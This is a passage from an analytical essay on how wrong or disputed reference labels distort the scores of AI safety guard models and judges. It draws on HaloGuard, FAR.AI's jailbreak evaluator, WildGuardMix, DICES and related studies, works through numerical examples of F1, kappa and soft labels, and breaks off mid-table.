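Some reference labels are wrong, meaning that they contradict the policy the rater was supposed to apply. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot promises a refund that staff have approved, and a rater marks the reply as breaking rule 4. That label is wrong because the rule forbids only refunds that staff have not approved. But if two raters disagree about whether a curt reply is an insult, both may have read the policy reasonably.

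A wrong label can make a correct judgement look like an error, or hide a real error if the judge makes the same mistake as the rater. Evaluators who want to correct a benchmark's labels usually start by checking the apparent errors.

### The HaloGuard review

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces two guard models from Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences. They judge whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, but they don't judge responses. The researchers wrote a detailed policy, which they call a constitution, and used it to generate more than 1.2 million training examples. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9%, against 87.0% for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen.

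The researchers then examined 1,420 of the guard's apparent failures from two rounds of testing on English prompts. They compared each failure with their constitution and gave it one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label is wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| The guard made a genuine error | 648 | 45.6% |
| Controversial | 41 | 2.9% |

The researchers attributed 77% of the misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the false alarms. Those percentages imply that the 1,420 failures included about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. The prompts labeled harmful in a benchmark but judged safe by the researchers included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination".

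To correct the scores, they counted each miss with a wrong label as a true negative and each false alarm with a wrong label as a true positive. All other failures remained failures. These are the results for the smaller guard:

| Score | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| False-positive rate | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| False-negative rate | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The size of the correction is hard to reproduce. Turning a miss into a true negative leaves precision unchanged, because precision depends only on flagged prompts. With the original precision of 91.8% and the corrected recall of 96.9%, F1 would be 94.3%, a point below the published figure. The researchers also attribute the lower false-positive rate almost entirely to the increase in true negatives. In a single pooled test, that would require the safe group to grow by about a third. Because misses were only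 9.5% of the harmful prompts, the test would need more than three times as many harmful prompts as safe ones. The published scores are averages over benchmarks, so tracing the differences would require the counts for each benchmark.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the corrected scores as a "conservative lower bound" because controversial cases still count against the guard, as do the failures that the researchers did not review. In one round, those unreviewed failures were 37% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses, and reviewing them could only raise the scores. The corrected scores could still be too high, however, because the review left out every case in which the guard's verdict matched the benchmark's label, and any wrong labels found there would lower them.

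### Why reviewing only failures raises the score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and a guard's outputs differ from 70 of the labels. Reviewers find that 30 of the 40 apparent misses are harmless prompts and that one of the 30 apparent false alarms is harmful. They then check the 930 agreements and find that 30 of the 360 prompts labeled harmful are harmless and 12 of the 570 labeled safe are harmful.

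| Labels | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 30 | 40 | 570 | 92.3% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| After reviewing failures | 361 | 29 | 10 | 600 | 92.6% | 97.3% | 94.9% |
| After reviewing everything | 331 | 59 | 22 | 588 | 84.9% | 93.8% | 89.1% |

Reviewing only the failures raises F1 by almost four points, while reviewing everything leaves it two points below its original value. The guard's decisions are the same in all three rows.

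When reviewers check only the guard's failures, each label they change removes an error from its record, and they never see the cases where changing a label would add one. In this example, the whole gain would disappear if 27 of the 360 shared "harmful" labels were wrong, even if every shared "safe" label were correct.

A review of failures misses any wrong label that the guard agrees with. How many it misses depends on whether the guard and the benchmark tend to make the same mistakes. If 50 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and the guard made its own mistakes on a random 5% of prompts, it would agree with only two or three of the wrong labels. The rest would show up as failures, so the review would cover nearly all the label errors. It is somewhat more plausible that HaloGuard's mistakes are independent of the benchmarks' mistakes, because its training labels came from the constitution and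 not from the benchmarks.

The corrected F1 could be too high or too low, so it isn't a lower bound. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, and accepted that in nearly all the false alarms they reviewed, the guard had wrongly flagged a harmless prompt. When a harmless prompt is both mislabeled and flagged, it counts as a true positive. This probably happens more often than chance would predict, since alarming words in a prompt can mislead both a rater and a guard.

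### Using the guard's own constitution as the standard

The researchers did the review themselves, and their account mentions no outside reviewers or blinding. But simple favouritism doesn't fit the results well, because reviewers who favoured the guard would have excused more than 3% of its false alarms.

The overturned labels could reflect a more lenient standard. If the constitution permits some things that the benchmarks forbid, even a careful reviewer will overturn many "harmful" labels and hardly any "safe" ones. The researchers instead suggest that raters tend to call borderline prompts harmful, which would produce the same pattern. Reviewing the failures against each benchmark's own policy would show which explanation is right.

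There is some evidence that the benchmarks and HaloGuard follow different policies. The researchers left out a benchmark of toxic language because HaloGuard is meant to detect harmful requests, and an insult typed at a chatbot isn't a request. But they kept ToxicChat, which covers toxic conversation, and OpenAI's moderation benchmark, whose categories include hate and harassment. A hateful message with no request in it could violate those benchmarks' policies but comply with HaloGuard's constitution. In that case the label wouldn't be wrong, although it would be fair to say that the benchmark tests for something HaloGuard wasn't built to detect.

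The corrected score also can't be compared with other guards' original scores. If PolyGuard-Qwen let the joke about men through, its score should get the same correction as HaloGuard's, and if it flagged the joke, it should lose a true positive. The correction added 4.4 points to HaloGuard's F1, more than its original lead of 3.9 points, so the ranking under corrected labels is unknown until someone rescores every guard.

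### A blind second pass on jailbreak labels

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used blind relabelling for a similar problem. Their organization, FAR.AI, measures how easily jailbreaks get dangerous help from leading AI models. An automated evaluator scores each response on how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A jailbreak counts as successful only if all three scores are high enough.

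Members of the team labelled 600 responses by hand to check the evaluator. It disagreed with 84 of their labels, producing 74 apparent misses and 10 apparent false alarms. The team then relabelled all 84 responses blind and settled the final labels, reversing 16 of the apparent misses and two of the apparent false alarms. The table's counts and F1 scores follow from these numbers and the published error rates.

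| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Agreement | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 186 | 10 | 74 | 330 | 86.0% | 28.5% | 2.9% | 81.6% |
| Final labels | 188 | 8 | 58 | 346 | 89.0% | 23.6% | 2.3% | 85.1% |

FAR.AI's reviewers reversed the labels on about a fifth of both the misses and the false alarms, compared with 77% of misses and 3% of false alarms in the HaloGuard review. Blinding may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also judged different material. FAR.AI's reviewers read responses and applied the same written criteria in both passes, while HaloGuard's researchers replaced the benchmarks' standards with their own.

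Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring an answer because they know where it came from, which matters most when they built the judge or want it to do well. It doesn't stop agreement from rising, because on a yes-or-no question, any change to a disputed label turns a disagreement into an agreement. If the reviewers had tossed a coin for each of the 84 disputed responses, they would have changed about 42 labels, and agreement would have risen from 86% to about 93%.

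Blinding also doesn't add expertise. The FAR.AI labellers knew about jailbreaks but weren't specialists in chemistry or biology. The criteria allowed for this by having them judge whether a response was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check, not whether it was accurate. But if a labeller can't recognize a key technical detail, a second blind labeller with the same background will probably miss it too.

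Timm and colleagues collected one piece of evidence about the labels nobody disputed. Two people independently labelled 20% of the sample, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With this mix of labels, 0.80 means the two people differed on roughly 10% of responses. If they were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, each would have mislabelled about 5%, or 30 responses out of 600.

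The second pass changed 18 labels, which would leave about a dozen mistakes among the 516 responses where the evaluator and the first label agreed. If those mistakes were split evenly between the two classes, F1 would be 82.4%, erasing most of the gain from the second pass. This estimate is rough, since some of the differences were probably reasonable disagreements. Still, it suggests that even in a carefully labelled set, there can be enough errors to matter among the responses where the evaluator and the label agree.

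### The WildGuardMix relabelling and the ceiling on F1

Label errors also limit the score a perfect judge can get. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that many developers use to train and test guard models. Without seeing the original labels, the students gave the same label for 72.5% of the prompts.

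| | Students: harmful | Students: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original label: harmful | a | 12.3% |
| Original label: safe | 15.2% | 72.5% − a |

Imagine a judge that always agrees with the students. Scored against the original labels, its false positives are 15.2% of the prompts and its false negatives are 12.3%, so:

F1 = 2a / (2a + 15.2% + 12.3%)

The value of a depends on how many prompts were originally labeled "harmful". If half were, a is 37.7% and F1 is 73%. F1 is 67% if 40% were, and 78% if 60% were. A judge that reproduced all the students' decisions would therefore have a mediocre F1.

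Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked hard prompts, so their results don't show that a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. They trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning that they disguised a request in a way that might fool a model. The prompts also came from the dataset's training portion, not from the test set that leaderboards use. Raters labelling prompts have to guess what a user wants, so the results may not carry over to labels on responses.

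The students' labels aren't clearly right either. Where more than one student labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55, or about 78% agreement if roughly half their labels were "harmful". They agreed with the original labels only slightly less often, so much of the 27.5% may be reasonable disagreement about ambiguous prompts.

The researchers' best evidence for the new labels is a training experiment. They trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels, and the new labels raised its average F1 on other data from 80.0% to 81.1%. This result is encouraging, but the gain is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

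The ceiling can be calculated for any benchmark with known label errors. Let h be the share of items labelled harmful, u the share of all items wrongly labelled harmful, and v the share wrongly labelled safe. A perfect judge gets:

Highest F1 for a perfect judge = 2(h − u) / (2(h − u) + u + v)

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, split evenly between harmful items labeled safe and safe items labeled harmful. If half the items are labeled harmful, a perfect judge gets 95% on precision, recall and F1. If only a tenth are, it gets 75% on all three, because the same number of mistakes is large compared with the number of violations. Benchmarks where violations are as rare as they are in practice therefore need more accurate labels than balanced ones. The model-voted labels in SafePyramid limit exact match in a similar way.

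An imperfect judge can score above this ceiling by learning the raters' mistakes. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained their small guard model on WildGuardMix's training portion and used its test portion as one of their benchmarks. This is common practice, but if both portions contain the same labelling mistake, such as calling every joke about a group harmful, a guard that learns it will score higher than one that applies the policy correctly.

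### Small gaps on leaderboards

Guard models often score within a point or two of each other. Zaratiana and colleagues report average F1 scores on prompts of 87.7% for GLiGuard, 88.0% for WildGuard and 89.4% for PolyGuard-Qwen. Those averages come from five benchmarks, all of which are among the seven HaloGuard uses. In tests by Ferrao and colleagues, four dedicated guards score between 80.4% and 80.9%.

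A few wrong labels can change the ranking of models this close together. Suppose two guards disagree on 50 of 1,000 test prompts. According to the labels, the first is right on 30 of those and the second on 20, so the first leads by one point of accuracy. If six of the 30 labels that favour the first guard are wrong, the second is actually ahead, 26 to 24. The other 950 labels don't affect the ranking, because the guards agree on those prompts. The prompts they disagree on are likely to be borderline ones, where raters make the most mistakes.

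Readers would be less likely to take such gaps seriously if the scores had error bars. Ferrao and colleagues give 95% intervals for two of their own models, calculated by bootstrapping: drawing new test sets at random from the original one and scoring the model on each. One model had an average F1 of 81.8% (80.7% to 83.0%) and the other 83.6% (82.4% to 84.7%). Differences of half a point, like those among the four guards, are much smaller than these intervals, which are each 2.3 points wide.

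These intervals only account for chance in which items were selected for the test. Resampling keeps the wrong labels, so a benchmark with a million items and a biased rater would have a tiny interval around the wrong score. An evaluator who has estimated the label error rates can account for them by also changing labels at random, at those rates, in each resampled set.

### Checking the agreements

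The best way to estimate that error rate is to have people relabel a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements. Mixing the two also improves the blinding, because reviewers who see only disputed items know that someone has already questioned each label and may be too ready to change it.

Reviewers who check every disagreement but only some of the agreements need to weight the results, as Pinterest does with its samples. In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose they relabel 80 of the 360 prompts that both the benchmark and the guard labeled harmful, and find seven mistakes. Each relabeled prompt represents 4.5 prompts, so the estimate for all 360 is about 32 mistakes, with a 95% interval from about 15 to 61. Because 27 mistakes would cancel the F1 gain from reviewing failures, and the interval includes 27, a sample of 80 couldn't show whether the guard's original F1 was too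 low or too high.

Relabelling all 360 would settle the question. The students in the WildGuardMix study took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about what the user wanted. At that speed, one person could label 360 prompts in under six hours. Long responses about chemistry or computer security would take much longer and need a specialist.

Using several models to find suspicious labels requires less human review, but it can also miss errors. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines samples from nine safety datasets and has three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, relabel them. Human reviewers then settle the 12,327 samples on which the models' labels conflict. That is a manageable number of difficult cases, but the reviewers never see an error that all three models make. A guard trained on the output of similar models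 would probably make the same error, and the benchmark would count it as correct.

Publishing the verdicts would let outsiders check a review and rescore other guards with the new labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the original and corrected scores side by side, so readers who don't trust the correction can ignore it. Its table of examples has five prompts, all misses that the researchers judged safe. A full release would list all 1,420 failures with the original label, the new verdict and the reason for it. It would be more useful if it gave separate verdicts under the benchmark's policy and the guard's, because only a verdict under the benchmark's policy can show that a label is wrong.

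## Disagreement among raters and the DICES dataset

Raters often disagree about how to label an AI output without any of them having made a mistake. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot tells a customer, "As I have explained twice, your neighbour has the parcel." Some careful raters will call this an insult under rule 3, and others will call it curt but acceptable.

Precision and recall require a single reference label for each output, and evaluators usually use the raters' majority vote. Both scores then measure the judge's agreement with that majority, so the same judge could get different scores with a different set of raters.

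### How DICES collected its ratings

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinion divides. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) released two sets of chatbot conversations with far more raters per conversation. In the conversations, people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into giving unsafe answers. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.

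The smaller set has 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 people in the US, who each rated every conversation. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 57 were women and 47 were men. By race and ethnicity, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The larger set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India.

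In the smaller set, raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Eight were about harmful content, four about unfair bias, two about polarizing topics and endorsements, and one each about misinformation and political affiliation. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". By this rule, 33% of the 36,400 verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure".

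The single-"yes" rule makes the verdict sensitive to mistaken answers. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions at random, about 15% of harmless replies would get an "unsafe" verdict. Some of the disagreement in DICES is therefore probably noise, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this noise from sincere differences of opinion.

Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. The researchers had aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe labels when they chose the conversations. If the experts called half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority, scored as a judge against the experts, would have a precision of 83%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 54%. *All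 that Agrees Is Not Gold*, a study of the same two sets of labels, links the disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons that raters gave.

Later researchers have used DICES in several ways. *SimBench* (2025) uses the larger set to test whether language models can simulate how groups of people answer questions, and *System1-Arena* (2026) takes 167 test items from each set. Some members of the original team extended the design to AI-generated images in 2025, and a separate group built a benchmark of deliberately borderline prompts in 2026.

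### Measuring agreement with kappa and alpha

Rare violations inflate raw agreement between raters, just as they inflate accuracy. Suppose two people each read 1,000 replies from the pharmacy chatbot.

| | Second rater: violation | Second rater: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: violation | 10 | 10 |
| First rater: compliant | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 replies, or 98%. But each calls only 2% of replies violations, so they would agree on most replies even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

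κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 2% of replies violations and agree on 98% of replies. If they rated independently, the chance that both would say "violation" is 0.02 × 0.02, and the chance that both would say "compliant" is 0.98 × 0.98, for an expected agreement of 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. If each rater had called half the replies violations, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

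F1 between the two raters is 50%, almost the same as kappa. The two statistics converge as the share of replies that both raters pass grows.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset. For yes-or-no labels, the distance is 0 or 1. The two pharmacy raters have an observed disagreement of 2% and an expected disagreement of 3.92%, so alpha is also 0.49. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. It uses the same scale as kappa and is negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict.

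*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle text and images, provides a real example of the pharmacy pattern. GPT-4o and human annotators usually agreed on whether a response was relevant, but kappa was only 0.63 because nearly all the responses were relevant.

The choice of statistic also changes which group in DICES appears most united. White raters agreed most when agreement was measured as the share who gave the most popular answer, but Latino raters agreed most when it was measured with a reliability statistic. This may be because raters who seldom call anything unsafe will often agree by default.

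### What a majority vote hides

Suppose 55 of 100 raters call a response harmful. A majority vote labels it "harmful", just as it would a response that all 100 raters called harmful. A judge that passes the first response agrees with 45 raters, but the error counts as one false negative, the same as if it had passed the second.

For example, a test might have ten responses labelled harmful, nine of them unanimously and one by 55 votes to 45. All raters call the remaining responses harmless. One judge's only error is missing the contested response, and another's is missing a unanimous one. Both have nine true positives, one false negative and an F1 of 94.7%.

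The label on the contested response also depends partly on chance. If 55% of people would call it harmful, a random panel of three would vote "harmless" by majority 43% of the time, and a panel of five 41% of the time. Even if 55 of 100 random raters called it harmful, the 95% confidence interval would be about 45% to 65%, so the vote wouldn't establish whether most people would call it harmful.

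The share of raters who label a response harmful is a score, and a majority vote sets its threshold at 50%. An auditor who considers a missed harm twice as bad as a false alarm would have reason to count a response as harmful when a third of raters label it harmful. Lowering the threshold would also label more DICES conversations unsafe, which might bring the crowd's labels closer to the experts' labels.

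### Keeping the distribution of ratings

Evaluators can keep the share of raters who voted "violation" as a "soft label" instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. One way to calculate F1 from soft labels is to split each response's count in proportion to the votes. If 55% of raters call a response a violation, flagging it counts as 0.55 of a true positive and 0.45 of a false positive, and passing it counts as 0.55 of a false negative.

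| Judge | F1 from majority labels | F1 from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all ten | 100% | 97.7% |
| Misses the contested response | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| Misses a unanimous response | 94.7% | 92.2% |

With soft labels, missing the violation that every rater flagged is the worse error, and either answer to the contested response has little effect on the score. No judge can score 100%, because any yes-or-no answer to the contested response contradicts many of the raters.

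If a judge outputs probabilities, evaluators can compare them with people's ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the yes-or-no labels from WildGuard, a guard model, were off by 0.403 on average, slightly worse than random guessing at 0.386. WildGuard's probabilities were off by 0.364, and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, was off by 0.263. A yes-or-no answer can only be 0 or 1, so it will be about half the scale away from any rating near the middle.

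Training on soft labels has had less success. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied social media posts that three annotators had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels. Both were right on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. A third classifier, which modelled individual annotators and averaged the results, was right on 54.5% of disputed posts.

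These results are weaker evidence about soft labels than they seem, because the researchers graded every classifier against the majority label. On a disputed post, at most two of the three annotators chose that label, so a randomly chosen annotator would match it no more than 67% of the time. By comparison, 58% isn't so low. Soft labels did lower the classifier's confidence in its mistakes. When it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 65%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

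The same dataset contains some evidence that the disputes aren't just due to careless reading. Annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

Soft labels preserve information that a majority vote discards, but they need many raters to be accurate. If three of five raters vote "harmful", the share of all people who would agree could plausibly be between about 23% and 88%. A deployed guard model must either block a response or let it through, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

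### The human ceiling

A judge's F1 is easier to interpret alongside a human rater's F1. Evaluators can estimate the human F1 by scoring each rater against the majority label of the other raters.

In a hypothetical set of 200 responses, 95% of people would call each of the first 50 harmful, 55% would say the same of each of the next 50, and 5% of each of the last 100. The majority therefore calls the first 100 harmful. An average rater would flag 75 of those and five of the others, for a precision of 94%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 83% against the majority. A judge with an F1 of 83% on this set therefore agrees with the majority about as well as a typical person does.

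Each rater's own vote has to be left out of the majority used to score them, because including it inflates agreement. With three raters and a response that splits people 55 to 45, a rater agrees with a majority that includes their own vote 75% of the time, while two raters picked at random agree only 50.5% of the time.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) made this kind of comparison with DICES in *Annotation alignment*. They asked five language models to rate the 350 conversations and measured the correlation between each model's ratings and the share of 112 human raters who had said "unsafe". A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The median human rater scored 0.51. GPT-4, then one of the leading models, scored 0.59 with yes-or-no ratings, higher than about four fifths of the human raters.

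But the average rating of three randomly chosen people scored 0.72, and when the researchers split the raters into two random halves, their averages had a correlation of 0.95. The usual "human ceiling" is the score of one typical person, so a judge can beat it by predicting the group's rating, and could score much higher than GPT-4 did.

GPT-4's disagreements with the crowd also followed a pattern, with GPT-4 somewhat more lenient about advice and somewhat stricter about bias. It passed 27 conversations that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. It flagged 21 that most people called safe, and 15 of those involved stereotypes or a neutral reply to a hateful remark.

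Given these 48 cases, GPT-4 matched the crowd's majority on 86% of conversations, while Google's experts matched it on 66%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts because Movva and colleagues had tuned GPT-4's prompt on the larger DICES set. Still, a model that predicts the crowd well could do badly against expert labels, so a claim of "human-level" performance means little unless the evaluator specifies which humans the model was compared with.

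Evaluators can also set the ceiling too high by excluding weak raters. Human raters in *PreAct-Bench* had an average F1 of 90.7% against the dataset's labels, but the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 30%. The average alpha between raters was 0.464. Two raters who were each 91% accurate on a balanced test and made independent mistakes would have an alpha of about 0.66. Under the same assumptions, the observed alpha corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%, so 90.7% may be too high for a typical rater.

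It can be hard to tell whether a model's agreement with human annotators is good without knowing how often the annotators agree with each other. Ovalle and colleagues report that the panel of language models that labelled training data for Iris matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. On responses, the panel did as well as a person if one annotator usually matches the other two 83% of the time, but much worse if annotators match each other 95% of the time.

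### Scores for each group of raters

When ratings are pooled, the majority can also outvote the people a rule is meant to protect. Suppose two groups of customers rate 1,000 pharmacy replies, and a judge flags 60 of the replies.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that most of the group calls harmful | 50 | 90 |
| Of those, flagged by the judge | 45 | 54 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
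| F1 | 82% | 72% |

The judge misses 5 replies that group A finds harmful and 36 that group B finds harmful. If three quarters of the raters come from group A, most of those 36 could lose their harmful label when the votes are pooled. For example, a reply that 90% of group B and 10% of group A call harmful gets only 30% of the total vote.

Group B calls more replies harmful than group A does, which raises precision and lowers recall for any judge that flags a fixed 60 replies. The F1 gap therefore doesn't prove that the judge is better at predicting group A's ratings. A lower threshold might raise the judge's F1 for group B and lower it for group A.

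Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, looked for such differences in DIVE, the successor to DICES for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and got 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Overall reliability was 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about.

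They then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other panels would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category, a small share that could still matter to the people depicted.

Two guard models and a majority of five raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse raters found harmful. The trained raters' result probably overstates how much they miss in general, because when votes were equally split, the researchers favored images that someone had submitted as unsafe but most trained raters had passed.

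Measuring agreement separately for each group of raters takes a lot of data. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4's ratings matched those of ten groups defined by race and gender, but 350 conversations and 112 raters were too few to rule one out. The correlation with GPT-4 could range from 0.44 to 0.64 by chance for a random set of raters as large as the group of Latina women.

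Demographics may also be the wrong way to group raters. In the GPT-4 comparison, raters of the same race and gender often differed from one another as much as raters in general did. Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while race had no significant effect on its own. Demographic and psychological traits together explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a person's ratings of other prompts, it predicted that person's ratings with an average error of 0.195, compared with 0.256 when they gave it the group's average ratings.

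Early attempts to simulate the groups with a language model, which would be cheaper than recruiting people, have had poor results. GPT-4 couldn't predict which DICES conversations Black, Asian or Latino raters would find more unsafe than white raters did. In the DIVE study, telling a small Gemma model which group to represent raised the correlation between its ratings and people's from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still too weak for it to replace human raters.

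### What raters write in the comment box

Fixed categories can hide a disagreement about what counts as harm. The DIVE raters could mark an image as biased, sexually explicit or violent, and could leave a comment. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed the raters' 5,372 comments.

Many comments described reactions that had no category. Fear was the most frequently mentioned emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images the raters had not marked as harmful. One rater found red paint "Scary without knowing it is paint", because most people would take it for blood. Others objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match the prompt. Raters also tended to think an image would harm others more than it harmed them.

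If a policy has no category for frightening images, a judge's flag on the red paint counts as a false positive, even if most people who saw the image were upset. The comments can help the policy's writers decide whether that is the right result. They may well decide that it is, since an ugly or badly drawn picture doesn't have to be a violation.

The comments can't show how common these reactions are. Raters commented on only 17% of the images they saw. A third of the raters wrote no comments, while 90 raters wrote more than 20 each, accounting for at least 35% of the total.

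The researchers' claims about moral reasoning call for even more caution. They used GPT-4o to tag the comments with moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. On a test set of Reddit posts, its F1 was 54% for care and 24% for purity, and its precision for purity was 31%. If its precision was no higher on the comments, more than two thirds of its purity tags there were wrong.

### A third label for contested cases

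Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. This lets a children's service and a crime-fiction website use the same model but treat contested cases differently, while those cases are still labelled as contested.

The third label works like a second threshold for scoring. Suppose a guard model is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. It labels 60 of the harmful responses and 2 of the harmless ones "unsafe", and another 30 harmful and 20 harmless ones "controversial".

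| Mode | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80.4% | 90% | 84.9% |
| Loose | 96.8% | 60% | 74.1% |

Ovalle and colleagues plot Qwen3Guard as the average of its two modes. In this example, the average F1 would be 79.5%, which no user would get because anyone deploying the model has to pick one mode. Reporting both results would be more useful.

Reference labels can have a middle category too. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, label the reasoning and answers of image-reading models as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Three models vote on each item, and three experts check every label in the test set. About 14% of the 2,000 test items are "potentially harmful". Counting them as harmful makes 54% of the test set positive, while counting them as safe makes it 40%. This choice can change a judge's F1 even if its answers stay the same.

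A case might get a middle label such as "controversial" because people disagree, because the harm is mild or because context is missing. Each reason calls for a different response, but the label doesn't show which one applies. It also replaces one disputed boundary with two, between "safe" and "controversial" and between "controversial" and "unsafe".

*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, includes the label "ambiguous". Kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators rose from 0.64 to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" versus "unsafe", counted as smaller disagreements. The researchers concluded that many differences come from borderline cases. The rise is weak evidence for this, because it is small and weighting the disagreements also changes the agreement expected by chance.

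### One policy and expert rulings

Another approach is to have the policy's owner settle disagreements. Auditors check whether an output broke a written policy, not whether people dislike it. Customers need consistent treatment, and developers need to know what to fix. If the pharmacy decides that curtness isn't an insult, raters who find the reply insulting should still mark it compliant.

DICES is weaker evidence against this approach than its disagreement rate suggests, because its raters gave their own judgements about broad kinds of harm. Specific criteria can produce much more agreement. The FAR.AI labellers, who worked from written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.80. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, got clear majority decisions more often by scoring one criterion at a time.

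Experts don't always agree either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same eight-factor rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40.

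The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where agreement would be most valuable. Their ratings differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and alpha for one factor was −0.203. Reliability can be low simply because the responses are similar in quality, much as kappa is low when violations are rare, but that would not explain the consistent differences between raters. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another wanted to keep the patient engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores might not match what any of them would recommend.

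The study had only three psychiatrists, and they rated quality and safety on a scale instead of deciding whether a response broke a rule. Yes-or-no rules might have produced more agreement. But the clinicians involved in *SAFE-Teen* also found consensus difficult. They concluded that clinical safety "can be quite subjective" and settled for workable standards.

An expert ruling can be binding without being the only defensible answer, and a judge's F1 against such rulings measures how well it follows them. The experts' choice of standard still matters, because if they ignore the people affected, a judge that matches their rulings will still look accurate. Publishing the raters' votes beside the final label, as DICES does, lets others see which rulings were close and rescore the judge without those cases.

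## Judges given a changed definition of safety

Even when experts settle every disputed label, the labels are valid only for the current policy. If the policy changes, the old F1 score still applies only if the judge follows the policy it is given. A judge can score well without doing so, because most safety policies forbid similar things and the judge has learned them in training.

Suppose the pharmacy offers hospital pharmacists a second version of its chatbot. This version may discuss dose changes but must not recommend products by brand, and it still must not insult anyone. Suppose also that a judge ignores both versions' policies and flags whatever it classifies as harmful.

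| Reply | Customer policy | Hospital policy | Judge's verdict |
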